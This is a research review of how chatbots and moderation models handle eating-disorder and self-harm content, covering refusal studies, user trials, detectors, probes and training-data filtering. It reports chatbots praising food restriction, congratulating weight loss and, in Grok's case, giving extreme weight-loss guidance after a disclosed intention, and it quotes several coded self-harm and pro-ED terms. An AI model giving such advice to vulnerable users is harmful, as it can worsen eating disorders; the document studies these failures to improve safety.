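The sample doesn't match the full set of 11,712 prompts either, so the percentages in the table can't stand for all of them. According to software that sorted all the answers, Qwen refused about 70% of the prompts in which both halves were risky, but it refused none of the 22 in the clinician's sample. The clinician was also one of the paper's authors, and the paper reports no safety ratings from a second clinician.

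In some answers, the model recognised the risk but still complied, telling the user to see a specialist and then giving the diet advice. The software counted only 0.24% of answers as partial refusals, the group that includes these. But it counted direct answers with some caution attached as non-refusals, so warnings followed by advice were probably more common than that. When a model answered without a warning, the study can't show whether it missed the risk or disregarded it.

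Small differences in wording also changed how often Llama refused. It answered 18% of the prompts that said "anorexia nervosa" and 27% of those that said "anorexia", though both names refer to the same illness. It answered 59% of those that said "binge eating disorder". If models refuse less often when a name is less formal or less familiar, they may refuse even less often when a prompt uses a community's code word, but the researchers didn't test that.

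They also searched the answers for "food noise", by which they mean language that could feed intrusive thoughts about food, and found it in nearly every answer that complied with a request. This is weaker evidence of harm because their word list includes "broccoli", "eggs" and "fresh". Some prompts asked whether the user could eat broccoli, so a plain yes that named the vegetable would count as food noise.

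### Good advice for somebody else

An answer to an ordinary question can be unsafe because the same advice can suit one person and harm another. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders. One of them, the psychologist Brittany Matheson, pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

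From the interviews, Winecoff and Klyman drew up seven kinds of risk:

- general advice about diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
- help with hiding symptoms
- thinspiration
- replies that reinforce a user's low opinion of themselves
- too much attention to the body
- stereotypes about who gets an eating disorder

Many safety tests cover only a small part of this problem. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, included eating disorders, but only content that enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm. It explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both known risk factors for eating disorders. A model could pass such a test and still give dieting advice to a child who is already eating too little.

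A category limited to explicit self-harm would probably also miss much of the help with hiding an illness. Someone who wants to keep an illness from their family may ask what sounds like a question about privacy. A question about warning signs could come from a worried parent or from a teenager who wants to avoid showing them. Concealment matters because treatment often begins with a relative noticing the illness.

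Winecoff and Klyman also object to tests that fold eating disorders into a general self-harm category, because the combined score can hide how a model does on each. Anthropic has since split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm in its tests, a change it made in April 2026, according to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

Better categories wouldn't solve the whole problem, because sometimes the message doesn't reveal the risk. A clinician can draw on a patient's history, tone and body language. Savannah Erwin, another of the experts, explained that when a patient asks why they need so much food, clinicians may respond to the uncertainty behind the question instead of arguing about the amount. A chatbot that receives the same question from a stranger has much less information, though it could ask why the person wants to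 know.

If a chatbot treated every question about food as a sign of illness, it would fail many people who just want to cook dinner. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Erin McAweeney of Graphika warned that removing everything would also take away material that helps people reduce harm.

Two cases in the paper show how easily a chatbot designed to help people can fail them. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist, described an early rule-based chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they wrote. Some named a visible sign of how thin they were, and the chatbot praised that too. Clinicians found the problem by reading the conversations, and the team redesigned the chatbot. In the other case, the National Eating Disorders Association in the US shut down its chatbot, Tessa, in 2023 after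 the chatbot gave weight-loss advice. The association said its technology provider had replaced the prewritten replies with a generative model without telling it.

The interviews show what specialists worry about, but not how often chatbots do these things. Winecoff and Klyman recruited first from their own networks and chose not to interview people about their own eating disorders, partly because the subject might distress them. They add a few examples from public chatbots. In one from July 2025, a user disclosed an unhealthy intention, and xAI's Grok then gave guidance on extreme weight loss. An unknown word can't explain that answer, because the user had already told Grok about the intention.

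### Ten days with a chatbot that knew

In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot much of the context that a general assistant lacks. They built it on GPT-4, told it to act as a mentor for people with eating disorders, and supplied each user's goals, warning signs and coping strategies. It could also look up earlier conversations. Twenty-six women with eating disorders used it in Korean for ten days.

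The chatbot still missed risks. When a participant with anorexia wrote that she had stopped herself from eating more snacks and found it stressful, it praised her for holding back. It congratulated another on losing weight. It told a third that everything she had eaten that morning was nutritious "except for the cookie", which could reinforce a belief that some foods are bad. GPT-4's training data presumably included every word in these messages, and the chatbot's instructions included information about the illness, but it gave encouragement that a person on an ordinary diet might welcome.

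The chatbot also made the opposite mistake, bringing up the illness when users were talking about something else. When one user said only that she felt tired, it reminded her that she tended to binge when tired. When another was upset because her mother had criticised her for donating to charity, it asked whether she had been purging. The information that led to these replies might also have helped it notice a risk.

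None of the women questioned the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had warned them that it could be harmful. Many trusted it because they thought AI learns from reliable data. Of the 25 who answered the final survey questions, 20 rated the chatbot helpful or very helpful, and 22 wanted to keep using one like it. A company that relied on complaints or user ratings would have missed these failures.

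The women may also have been right that the chatbot helped them. The participant it praised for resisting snacks said it also suggested talking to her husband, who then looked into hospital treatment. Others found that it distinguished overeating from binge eating better than their friends did. After ten days, participants as a group were less worried about their illness and more confident in treatment. But there was no comparison group, and people can feel less worried without getting better. Choi and colleagues don't report how many replies were harmful, so we can't weigh them against the useful ones.

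Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, examined what younger users might encounter. They wrote scripts for ten invented children aged 10 to 15 and ran each script once on ChatGPT 3.5 and once on Claude Instant, for a total of 20 conversations. Some of the children were curious about weight or diets, and some were worried about their bodies. Two were underweight and wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret, as a child with an eating disorder might.

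In nearly every reply, both chatbots told the children to talk to a trusted adult or a professional. When the two children with a possible eating disorder rejected this advice, the chatbots suggested ways to talk constructively with their parents. But the chatbots didn't ask for more information, and they never named a specific service such as the NHS. They discouraged extreme diets but also gave advice that could encourage restriction. When asked about dieting, they sometimes listed commercial diets even though the child had already given an age.

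Sheen and colleagues ran the scripts between December 2023 and January 2024, and companies have since replaced both models. The conversations still show a pattern to look for, in which a chatbot gives sensible general advice and doesn't adjust its responses when a child says something alarming.

### Do newer models do better?

Tests suggest that newer models handle explicit danger well but still struggle with eating disorders. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared six general models with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They used ten prompts on suicide and self-harm and ten on eating disorders, all from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They ran each prompt 100 times, and another language model judged whether the answers were potentially harmful.

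| Potentially harmful answers (%) | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7 | 38.1 |
| Ash | 0.4 | 8.4 |

Every model did worse on eating disorders, and OpenAI's two later models did worse than GPT-5 on both subjects. In a separate test of obviously dangerous requests, all the models responded safely nearly every time. Whether a model refuses such requests therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it handles other questions about the same subject.

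Repeating ten prompts gives a precise result for those ten, but much less information about the thousands of other ways to ask. If a model always fails on one of the ten, its failure score rises by ten points. Four of the paper's six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on Ash's lead. The test also left out the system prompts and other protections that companies add to their products.

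The startup Mpathic found a similar gap in longer conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that it tested six major models on suicide risk, using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns designed by 50 clinicians. Its eating-disorder test included indirect signs that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. GeekWire reported that the models as a group performed best on suicide risk and worst on eating disorders. The models could presumably define "discipline", so they more likely had trouble recognizing when the word concealed an eating disorder.

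Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, similarly found that companies had greatly improved their chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts, but that the chatbots still failed to recognise warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders. In a later review, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and maintained this response when they pushed back or changed the subject.

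Results for self-harm vary between products, though. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which researchers posed as teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or substance use in 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. Alison Giovanelli, a clinical psychologist, told the magazine that some chatbots teenagers use in a crisis "just perform very, very poorly".

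A new model can also do worse than the one before it. In its report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company said it had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on its own site, and was still working on the problem in training. Those changes protect people who use that site, but a business that builds its own chatbot on the same model may write different instructions.

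### How far do staged prompts predict real conversations?

Staged prompts let researchers change one detail at a time, but the results can't show how often harm happens in real use. A model that gives harmful answers to half of a set of difficult prompts doesn't necessarily do so in half of its real conversations about eating disorders. Real users may ask easier questions, reveal what they mean gradually over several weeks, or use words that no researcher thought to include.

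Anthropic runs its own tests of suicide and self-harm conversations without the system prompt, to get a clearer view of the underlying model. This helps the company improve the model, but it doesn't measure exactly what users of the finished product will see. The company also notes that users' intentions are often ambiguous, so even the graders may not know what the right answer was.

In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models posts from eating-disorder communities on Reddit. Clinicians examined 100 of the replies and found harmful content from all four models, including replies that reinforced disordered behaviour or missed emotional cues. But the posts dated from before the COVID-19 pandemic, so their slang was old, and the people who wrote them were addressing other members and might have explained themselves differently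 to a chatbot.

Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, looking only for suicide risk and self-injury. Ash has a separate safety classifier that checks what users write. A language model searched the conversations for risks the classifier had missed, and clinicians confirmed 80 cases. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them. In the other three, all about self-injury, neither Ash nor the classifier had done so.

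One of those three involved an ambiguous use of "SH" at the end of a conversation. In another, Ash calmed the user without giving a crisis line, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The audit counted both as failures, although the second user may have got what they needed.

One user in the conversations had also made up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which no public glossary could have contained, and explained it to Ash. When the user later wrote only in symbols, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but Ash recognised their meaning and gave crisis resources. The classifier would have needed the earlier explanation to interpret them. This is only one case, but it shows that a chatbot can learn a new code from a user.

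Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to check for risks that the search had missed. Six involved suicide risk or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers estimate from this that Ash fails to respond to a risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is low partly because only 1% of the conversations contained a risk. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, so the random sample can't rule out that Ash misses nearly half of the users at risk.

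The audit covered only people who had agreed to share their data, and it didn't look for eating disorders. It also would have counted a conversation as harmless if the user wrote in a code that neither the language model nor the clinicians recognised.

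## Can language models find coded material on platforms?

Platforms have to find a small number of harmful posts among a huge number of harmless ones, usually without asking the writers what they meant. Language models can do part of this job well, but many published scores overstate how reliable they would be in practice, because about half the posts in a typical test are harmful, a far larger share than on a platform.

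Suppose a platform checks one million posts and 0.2% of them, or 2,000, are harmful. A detector with 90% recall flags 1,800 of these. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 998,000 harmless posts, it adds 9,980 false alarms. Only 1,800 of its 11,780 flags are then correct, a precision of about 15%.

If researchers tested the same detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 10, and they could report 99% precision. To reach even 50% precision on the platform with the same recall, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 500 harmless posts.

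The 0.2% is an assumption, but a study of eating-disorder videos shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *Tied In on TikTok* (Bickham, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to sort 43,040 videos into four categories: pro-ED, recovery, personal experience of an eating disorder, and social support. The researchers compared Gemini's labels with human labels on two samples of 200 videos. Of the videos Gemini labeled pro-ED, 93% were labeled correctly in one sample and 67% in the other.

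Gemini hadn't necessarily done worse on the sample with the lower score. The published percentages imply that one sample contained 52 pro-ED videos and the other only 8. Gemini made 3 false flags in the first case and 4 in the second, so it wrongly flagged about 2% of the other videos both times. Its precision fell because there was less to find. (The 67% is also a rough figure, since it depends on just 12 flags.)

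All these videos were about eating disorders. Across all of TikTok, pro-ED videos would be much rarer, which would lower precision further, but most of the other videos would be easier to rule out. We can't tell from this study which effect would be larger.

### Telling a model what to look for

Gemini worked from a prompt, without extra training. A moderator can use a model this way by giving it a post, some definitions and perhaps a few examples, and asking for a decision. This is quick to set up, and the moderator can change the instructions the same day if a new term appears.

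Including a glossary in the prompt helps only with the words it lists. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) instead tried describing how people make codes. They sorted codes into 11 types, including altered spellings, similar sounds, abbreviations, ciphers, pictures and new meanings for existing words. The types do not depend on the subject of a post or the writer's reasons for disguising it.

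This might help with unseen words because people usually reuse old methods to make new codes. The changes that turned "thighgap" into "thyghgapp" would work on almost any word, so a model looking for altered letters might recognise a spelling that is new to it. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the study, 257 (15%) combined two or more methods, and a model that can recognise each method may be able to work out the combination.

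To test the idea, the researchers collected 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two annotators first decided whether each post contained a coded meaning, then which type it was. About 45% of the posts contained one. Three models then judged the posts using the same four examples, with and without the list of types. The models judged 800 of the Chinese reviews that Wan, Li and Huang had collected and labelled in the same way. The researchers did not adapt the list to Chinese.

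| Posts or reviews judged correctly (%) | English, no list | English, with list | Chinese, no list | Chinese, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 62.9 |

The Chinese results are the better evidence that the list carries over, because the language, words and annotators were all different. But the researchers didn't separate words that appeared in the models' training data from words that didn't. The list plausibly helps with new words, but this study doesn't show that directly.

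An incomplete list can be worse than none. Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older lists, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate on the English posts than it was with no list. Perhaps a model given a partial list gives less weight to anything that isn't on it.

The new list helped most with codes that follow a rule. GPT-5.4 found 59% of the posts containing ciphers without the list and 95% with it. For ordinary words with a new meaning, the share rose from 56% to 71%. A model can turn "ehtilb" into "blithe" if it checks for words written backwards, but it still has to recognize that "blithe" refers to self-harm.

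The list also made the models more likely to report codes that weren't there. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words, the list raised the share it found from 48% to 62% but lowered the share of its marks that were correct from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the method for early screening and warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

The posts in this study covered many subjects, so a platform would still have to find out what a flagged post was about and whether it could hurt anyone.

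A text prompt also leaves out whatever is in the pictures. In *BigTokDetect*, Chu, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for videos that promote muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with not being muscular enough. Sixteen specialists in eating disorders and body image labelled over 2,200 TikTok videos, about 60% of which had no intelligible speech. Models that could use images and sound as well as text did 5% to 15% better than models with text alone, and the images helped most.

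Prompted commercial models were best at sorting these videos into broad categories, such as food or exercise, with a top score of 82.9%. Smaller models trained on the specialists' labels did better on narrower categories, where the best score was 69.0%. But many of the harmless videos came from general trending hashtags such as "#travel", and a travel video is much easier to rule out than an ordinary gym video. The specialists often disagreed until they had discussed the difficult cases.

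### Training on labelled posts

Researchers can train a model on posts that people have labelled, instead of writing instructions for it. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for self-harm in *Just a Scratch*. They collected 4,206 posts from Reddit groups about self-harm and mental health, and had ChatGPT write another 1,000 for training. Annotators labelled each post as self-harm or not. They also marked phrases as casual mentions, such as a dark joke about spilling coffee, or as signs of serious intent.

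The team then made a table of 100 emoji, listing each one's usual meaning, its meaning in posts about self-harm, and how likely it is to appear in a casual mention or a serious one. A broken heart, for example, has a "medium" chance of appearing in a casual mention and a "high" chance in a serious one. The model received this information along with the post.

The researchers tried several combinations with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

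| How Llama 3.1 was prepared | F1 for detecting self-harm |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 0.74 |
| Prompt with a few examples | 0.79 |
| Training on post labels | 0.83 |
| Training on post labels, with the emoji table | 0.86 |
| Training on post labels and marked phrases | 0.84 |
| Training on post labels and marked phrases, with the emoji table | 0.88 |

Training helped more than examples did, and the emoji table added another 0.03 or 0.04 to the score. The table may be less useful elsewhere because emoji in this dataset matched the labels suspiciously well. One emoji appeared 1,337 times in self-harm posts and 56 times in the others, while another appeared 3 times in self-harm posts and 721 times in the others. A model could score well by learning which emoji went with which label. The researchers also took some of the table's emoji from the same collection of posts, so the ratings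 may reflect that collection's peculiarities.

The distinction between casual and serious phrases has a similar problem. Every post labelled as not self-harm contained a casual mention, but only 34 of the 2,499 self-harm posts did, so there are very few examples of people who joke about self-harm and also injure themselves. Members of self-harm communities often make bleak jokes, so a model trained on these posts might too often treat a joke as a sign that the writer is safe.

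*Triaging Casual From Critical*, by Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, uses private Instagram conversations that 151 people aged 13 to 21 donated to research. Outside researchers rarely get to see such messages. An earlier team had picked out the conversations that used the language of self-harm or suicide and divided them by topic into 2,019 segments. Each segment was about the writer's own experience, about somebody else's, or an exaggeration, such as saying that homework is killing you.

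The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text. It was 99% accurate at deciding whether a message contained any self-harm or suicide language. When they removed the telltale keywords, accuracy fell to 88%, and the model was wrong about one in five of the messages it flagged.

Testing models on messages with the plain word deleted is a rough guide to how well they would find messages that use a code word instead. The test may overestimate detection, because the people who wrote these messages had used the plain word and had no reason to disguise the rest. It may also underestimate detection, because a code word leaves a clue that deletion removes.

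Deciding whose experience a message described was harder. The model was 89% accurate when given one message and 91% accurate when given a segment of 15 to 20. Other people's replies often accounted for the improvement. In one conversation, the model classified a suicidal message as an exaggeration until it was also given a friend's pleas to the writer. In another, it classified a remark about a cut as serious until it was given the later messages, which showed that the "blood" was food.

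The overall accuracy does not show that the model did worst on disclosures of the writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts. It recognised 73% of these from a single message and 79% with the surrounding conversation, so even with that context it missed about one in five of the cases that matter most. Of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues sorted by type, 39 were real disclosures that the model took for exaggeration.

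The paper also gives conflicting counts. In the text, 1,262 of the segments were personal disclosures and 498 were exaggerations, but a table swaps the two numbers. This makes it hard to say how common real disclosures were in the data.

In both studies, annotators decided what the posts meant without input from the people who wrote them. If the annotators didn't recognise a code, they would probably have labelled the post as harmless, and the model would then have learned to ignore that code. Testing wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because it relied on the same annotators' labels.

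### Reading a model's internal states

A model may detect that a post is about self-harm without mentioning it in its answer. Researchers can look for this by examining the numbers the model computes as it reads the post.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the results of the previous layer into a new list of numbers. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros took the list for the last fragment of each post, because by then the model has read everything before it. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell self-harm posts from other posts using only that list. The probe computes

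probability of self-harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, w·a is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The language model itself doesn't change, and it doesn't have to answer a question about the post.

The researchers trained a probe for every layer of four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on two sets of social media posts, one of 400 and one of 600. Half the posts in each set were about self-harm. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen self-harm post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen post from the other half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

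The best probes reached 0.92 to 0.97 on the larger set but only 0.70 to 0.82 on the smaller one, probably because the smaller set contained more figurative language. The choice of posts affected the scores more than the choice of model did. The best results came from the last few layers, which suggests that the models form a clear representation of self-harm only near the end of their processing.

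As a simpler alternative to a probe, the researchers also averaged the lists for self-harm posts, subtracted the average for the other posts, and used the difference as a direction. A post's score is how far it lies along that direction. The two groups' scores overlapped more in Google's Gemma 3 than in the other models, although Gemma's probes were among the best. Gemma apparently spreads the information over many numbers, so a single direction misses much of it. The direction also changed greatly between the early and late layers, so a company couldn't find it in one layer and use it throughout the model.

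The probes missed posts that referred to self-harm through metaphors, news stories, legal matters or pop culture. Their false alarms were mostly mental health campaigns, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else in crisis.

The researchers didn't test coded vocabulary. If a model has never learned that "#blithe" refers to self-harm, a probe can't find that meaning in the model's internal numbers unless the rest of the post suggests it. Probes could be more useful for codes that a model knows but explains only when the prompt contains a hint, as GPT-3 often did with political dog whistles. A probe might detect such knowledge without the hint, but this requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give outsiders.

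### Giving a questionnaire to a tuned model

Researchers can also look for harmful communities instead of harmful posts. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Reveal Unhealthy Diet and Body Concerns*, started with 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and related subjects, posted by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. They grouped users who often retweeted each other and used GPT-4 to summarise what each of the largest groups talked about. After merging similar groups, they had six, including a pro-ED community and one that strongly criticised it.

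The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each group and had it write new ones. To check that the copies had learned to write like their groups, they used a classifier that correctly identified the group behind a real tweet 80% of the time. It identified the correct group for 81% of the tweets written by the trained copies and 27% of those written by the ordinary model.

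Finally, the researchers gave each copy a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for eating disorders. They repeated every question 50 times and kept the most common answer. On a 0-to-100 scale of concern about weight, the pro-ED copy scored 45.0 and the copy trained on critics of the pro-ED community scored 13.3. The copy for people discussing keto and other diets scored 33.3, and the remaining three scored between 13.3 and 16.7.

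These scores are hard to interpret. The questionnaire includes questions such as whether someone has fasted in the past three months. A language model does not eat, so its answers summarise how a group writes about weight. Chu and colleagues suggest that the diet community may be a gateway to eating disorders, but people who follow a strict diet for a medical reason might also write a lot about weight. To find out what the scores mean, researchers would have to compare them with real members' answers.

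The method also probably discarded much of the coded vocabulary. Before training, the researchers removed all hashtags and emoji. In the larger groups, they kept the tweets that were most predictable to another language model, which would tend to exclude unusual spellings. The trained copies may have learned a community's attitudes mostly from its plainer posts.

Grouping accounts by retweets may be more useful than the questionnaire for finding coded material. It depends on whose posts people share, so it can connect two accounts even if nobody understands their words, and it separated the pro-ED community from its critics before any training. But the researchers found the tweets by searching for terms such as "thinspo", so a community that avoided every term on their list wouldn't have appeared. A person's place in the network also doesn't show whether they are ill or encourage illness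 in others.

### People who use the words without promoting harm

People in recovery use much of the same vocabulary as people who are still ill, so detectors both raise false alarms and miss real cases. The probes wrongly flagged posts that campaigned for mental health or began with a warning. Ghosh and colleagues describe a missed case, in which someone wrote that they were struggling with self-harm again and added recovery hashtags. Two of the study's three models labelled the post as not self-harm, partly because it sounded hopeful.

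A platform therefore can't solve the problem by exempting posts with recovery tags. Exempting whatever a model classifies as recovery would also be risky. In the sample with more pro-ED videos, over half of the videos that Gemini classified as recovery belonged in another category, though Bickham and colleagues don't say how many of those were pro-ED.

A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose 5,000 of the million posts in the earlier example come from people in recovery, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those posts. That produces 1,000 false alarms, about a tenth of the total, from 0.5% of the posts. The overall rate could still be 1%, so nobody would notice the higher rate for this group unless they counted its posts separately.

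In the Twitter study, software for detecting abusive language gave its highest scores to the community that opposed the pro-ED one. A platform that relied on such software could penalise critics of pro-ED material more than the people who post it.

The most detailed evidence on this kind of error concerns slurs. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it with each other to express pride or affection, but the same word from an outsider may be an attack. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four systems built for moderation and one older tool on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

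The systems agreed with the community members little more often than chance would predict. Their kappa scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Only two systems were more accurate than a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been, and only after the prompt included definitions. Most did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

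One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its makers designed it mainly to check what people ask chatbots, so this result doesn't show that it fails at that task, but companies do reuse such tools for other purposes. The basic prompt also put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, and only the longer prompt with definitions included that instruction.

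Definitions improved some systems and made others worse. The F1 of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. But it also became less likely to flag hateful posts, so part of the gain came with more missed abuse. The general models began to repeat the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever answer they gave. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

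Models can agree with people much more closely on other subjects. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026), a model rated the harmfulness of coded posts about climate change, and its agreement with experts reached a kappa of 0.73. Reclaimed slurs may be harder to judge because their meaning depends so much on who is speaking, which is often unclear from the post.

Self-harm slang presents some of the same difficulty. A member may use a cute name for an injury to encourage others, to ask for help, or to talk about something that happened years ago. The surrounding conversation might help a model distinguish these uses where better definitions won't, although including it raised overall accuracy by only two percentage points in the Instagram study.

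### What happens as the words age

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a detector of pro-ED or self-harm posts loses accuracy. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* argues that it happens fast, because a fixed set of labelled posts captures the references of one period. The same team's earlier set of TikTok videos covers a single year. The paper adds that research on this material can take more than one or two years to appear, by which time the communities have moved on.

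Some indirect evidence supports their view of detectors that learn particular words. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two older kinds of classifier and tested them on posts found with different search terms from the ones in the training posts. Both were about 68% accurate, compared with 55% for always answering "no code". The language models did much better on the same posts, but they may already have known many of the words.

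Language models should go out of date more slowly because they can often judge a post by the words around a coded term, as they did in the misinformation experiment by Fillies and colleagues.

To see how ageing could affect a platform, suppose the detector from the earlier example finds 90% of harmful posts that use familiar terms and 50% of those that use new ones. If a tenth of harmful posts use new terms, recall is 86%. If that share grows to 60%, recall drops to 66% and, with the same 9,980 false alarms, precision falls from about 15% to 12%. The company might not notice, because the posts the detector misses don't appear in its reports.

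Once a coded term becomes widely known, journalists, parents and people in recovery start to use it, and community members may abandon it. A detector that still treats the term as a strong sign of harm will then flag more and more harmless posts. For example, much of what people wrote about "SkinnyTok" in 2025 was criticism or news.

A prompt is the easiest detector to update, since a moderator only has to rewrite the instructions, but somebody has to notice the new term first. A trained classifier needs new labelled posts, so people have to keep looking at the material. A probe needs retraining whenever the company changes its language model, because each model represents text with different internal numbers. Language models can also reword text so that detectors miss it, which could make codes change faster than when people had to invent every variation themselves.

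Researchers could use posts they already have to measure how a detector's performance declines over time. They would train the detector on posts up to a certain month and test it on posts from each later month, keeping harmful posts as rare in the test data as they are on the platform. They should report recall separately for posts with new terms, and false alarms separately for posts by people in recovery. A platform could run the same test on its own data every month to see when its detector needs new training examples.

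## Would models be safer if this vocabulary were left out of their training?

A company could delete the posts of pro-ED and self-harm communities from a model's training text, so that the model never learned their vocabulary. The model then couldn't use the words unprompted, and it might be less likely to repeat the attitudes that come with them. *Food Noise & False Safety* suggests that models trained on forums where people treat disordered eating as normal may present it as ordinary nutritional advice. But a model that never learned a code word also can't recognise it, so it might miss what a user in distress was saying.

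No one seems to have published an experiment that removed eating-disorder or self-harm text and tested the result, even in the 2026 papers on filtering and unlearning. The closest evidence comes from models whose developers removed or added insults, biology or medicine.

### How much of this material is in the training text?

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 3 million pages from three web-text collections used for pretraining. One category, "self-inflicted harm", covered suicide, extreme dieting, pro-anorexia communities and substance abuse. Harmful pages in this category made up 0.9% of the sample from Common Crawl, which is largely unfiltered, 0.4% of C4 and 1.6% of FineWeb. FineWeb had the highest share even though its makers filter it for quality, perhaps because the filters remove shopping sites and keep pages about health.

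The true shares could be lower. Judging by its precision and recall for this category in a test against human labels, GPT-4o found 10 of the 12 harmful pages and wrongly flagged 7 others. A filter that made such mistakes would delete a lot of useful text, because the same collections contain many recovery programmes and clinical guidelines. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit of pretraining filters, makes a similar point about medical text. One annotator objected that removing a sentence would mean a "loss of health related infos for people with the condition".

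Mendu and colleagues also provide some support for removal. They had six models without safety training continue the openings of web passages. In the self-inflicted harm category, the models continued harmless openings with harmful text about 15% of the time, the highest rate of the five categories. The researchers ended the openings where harmful text was most likely to follow, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

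Some developers already filter their training data, though not necessarily for this vocabulary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that companies share filters for material such as child sexual abuse images and bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having it. That reasoning is weaker for coded vocabulary, because a developer benefits from a model that understands its users.

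### Removing toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the training text in one way at a time. For some models, they removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective API, a tool that rates text for insults, profanity and threats. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text and how well the models recognised it.

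| Change to the C4 training text | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Light toxicity filter | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Medium toxicity filter | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Heavy toxicity filter | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Compared with a model trained on all the text, the model trained with the heaviest filter produced half as much toxic output and was only 5% worse at recognizing toxic text. However, the researchers gave every model further training on labelled toxic examples before the recognition test, which may have made up for some of the loss.

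The loss was also much larger than average on difficult material. With the heaviest filter, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on one set of examples, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on a set that people had written to fool classifiers. Coded posts probably resemble the second set more, since their writers often want software to miss them.

Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smallest differences may be chance. The heaviest filter also removed 39% of the text, and a model might get worse just from having less text to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the least toxic documents improved recognition.

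### Adding toxic text and steering the model afterwards

Companies usually train a model further after pretraining, before they release it, so that it behaves well. Including toxic text in the pretraining data might make that easier. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

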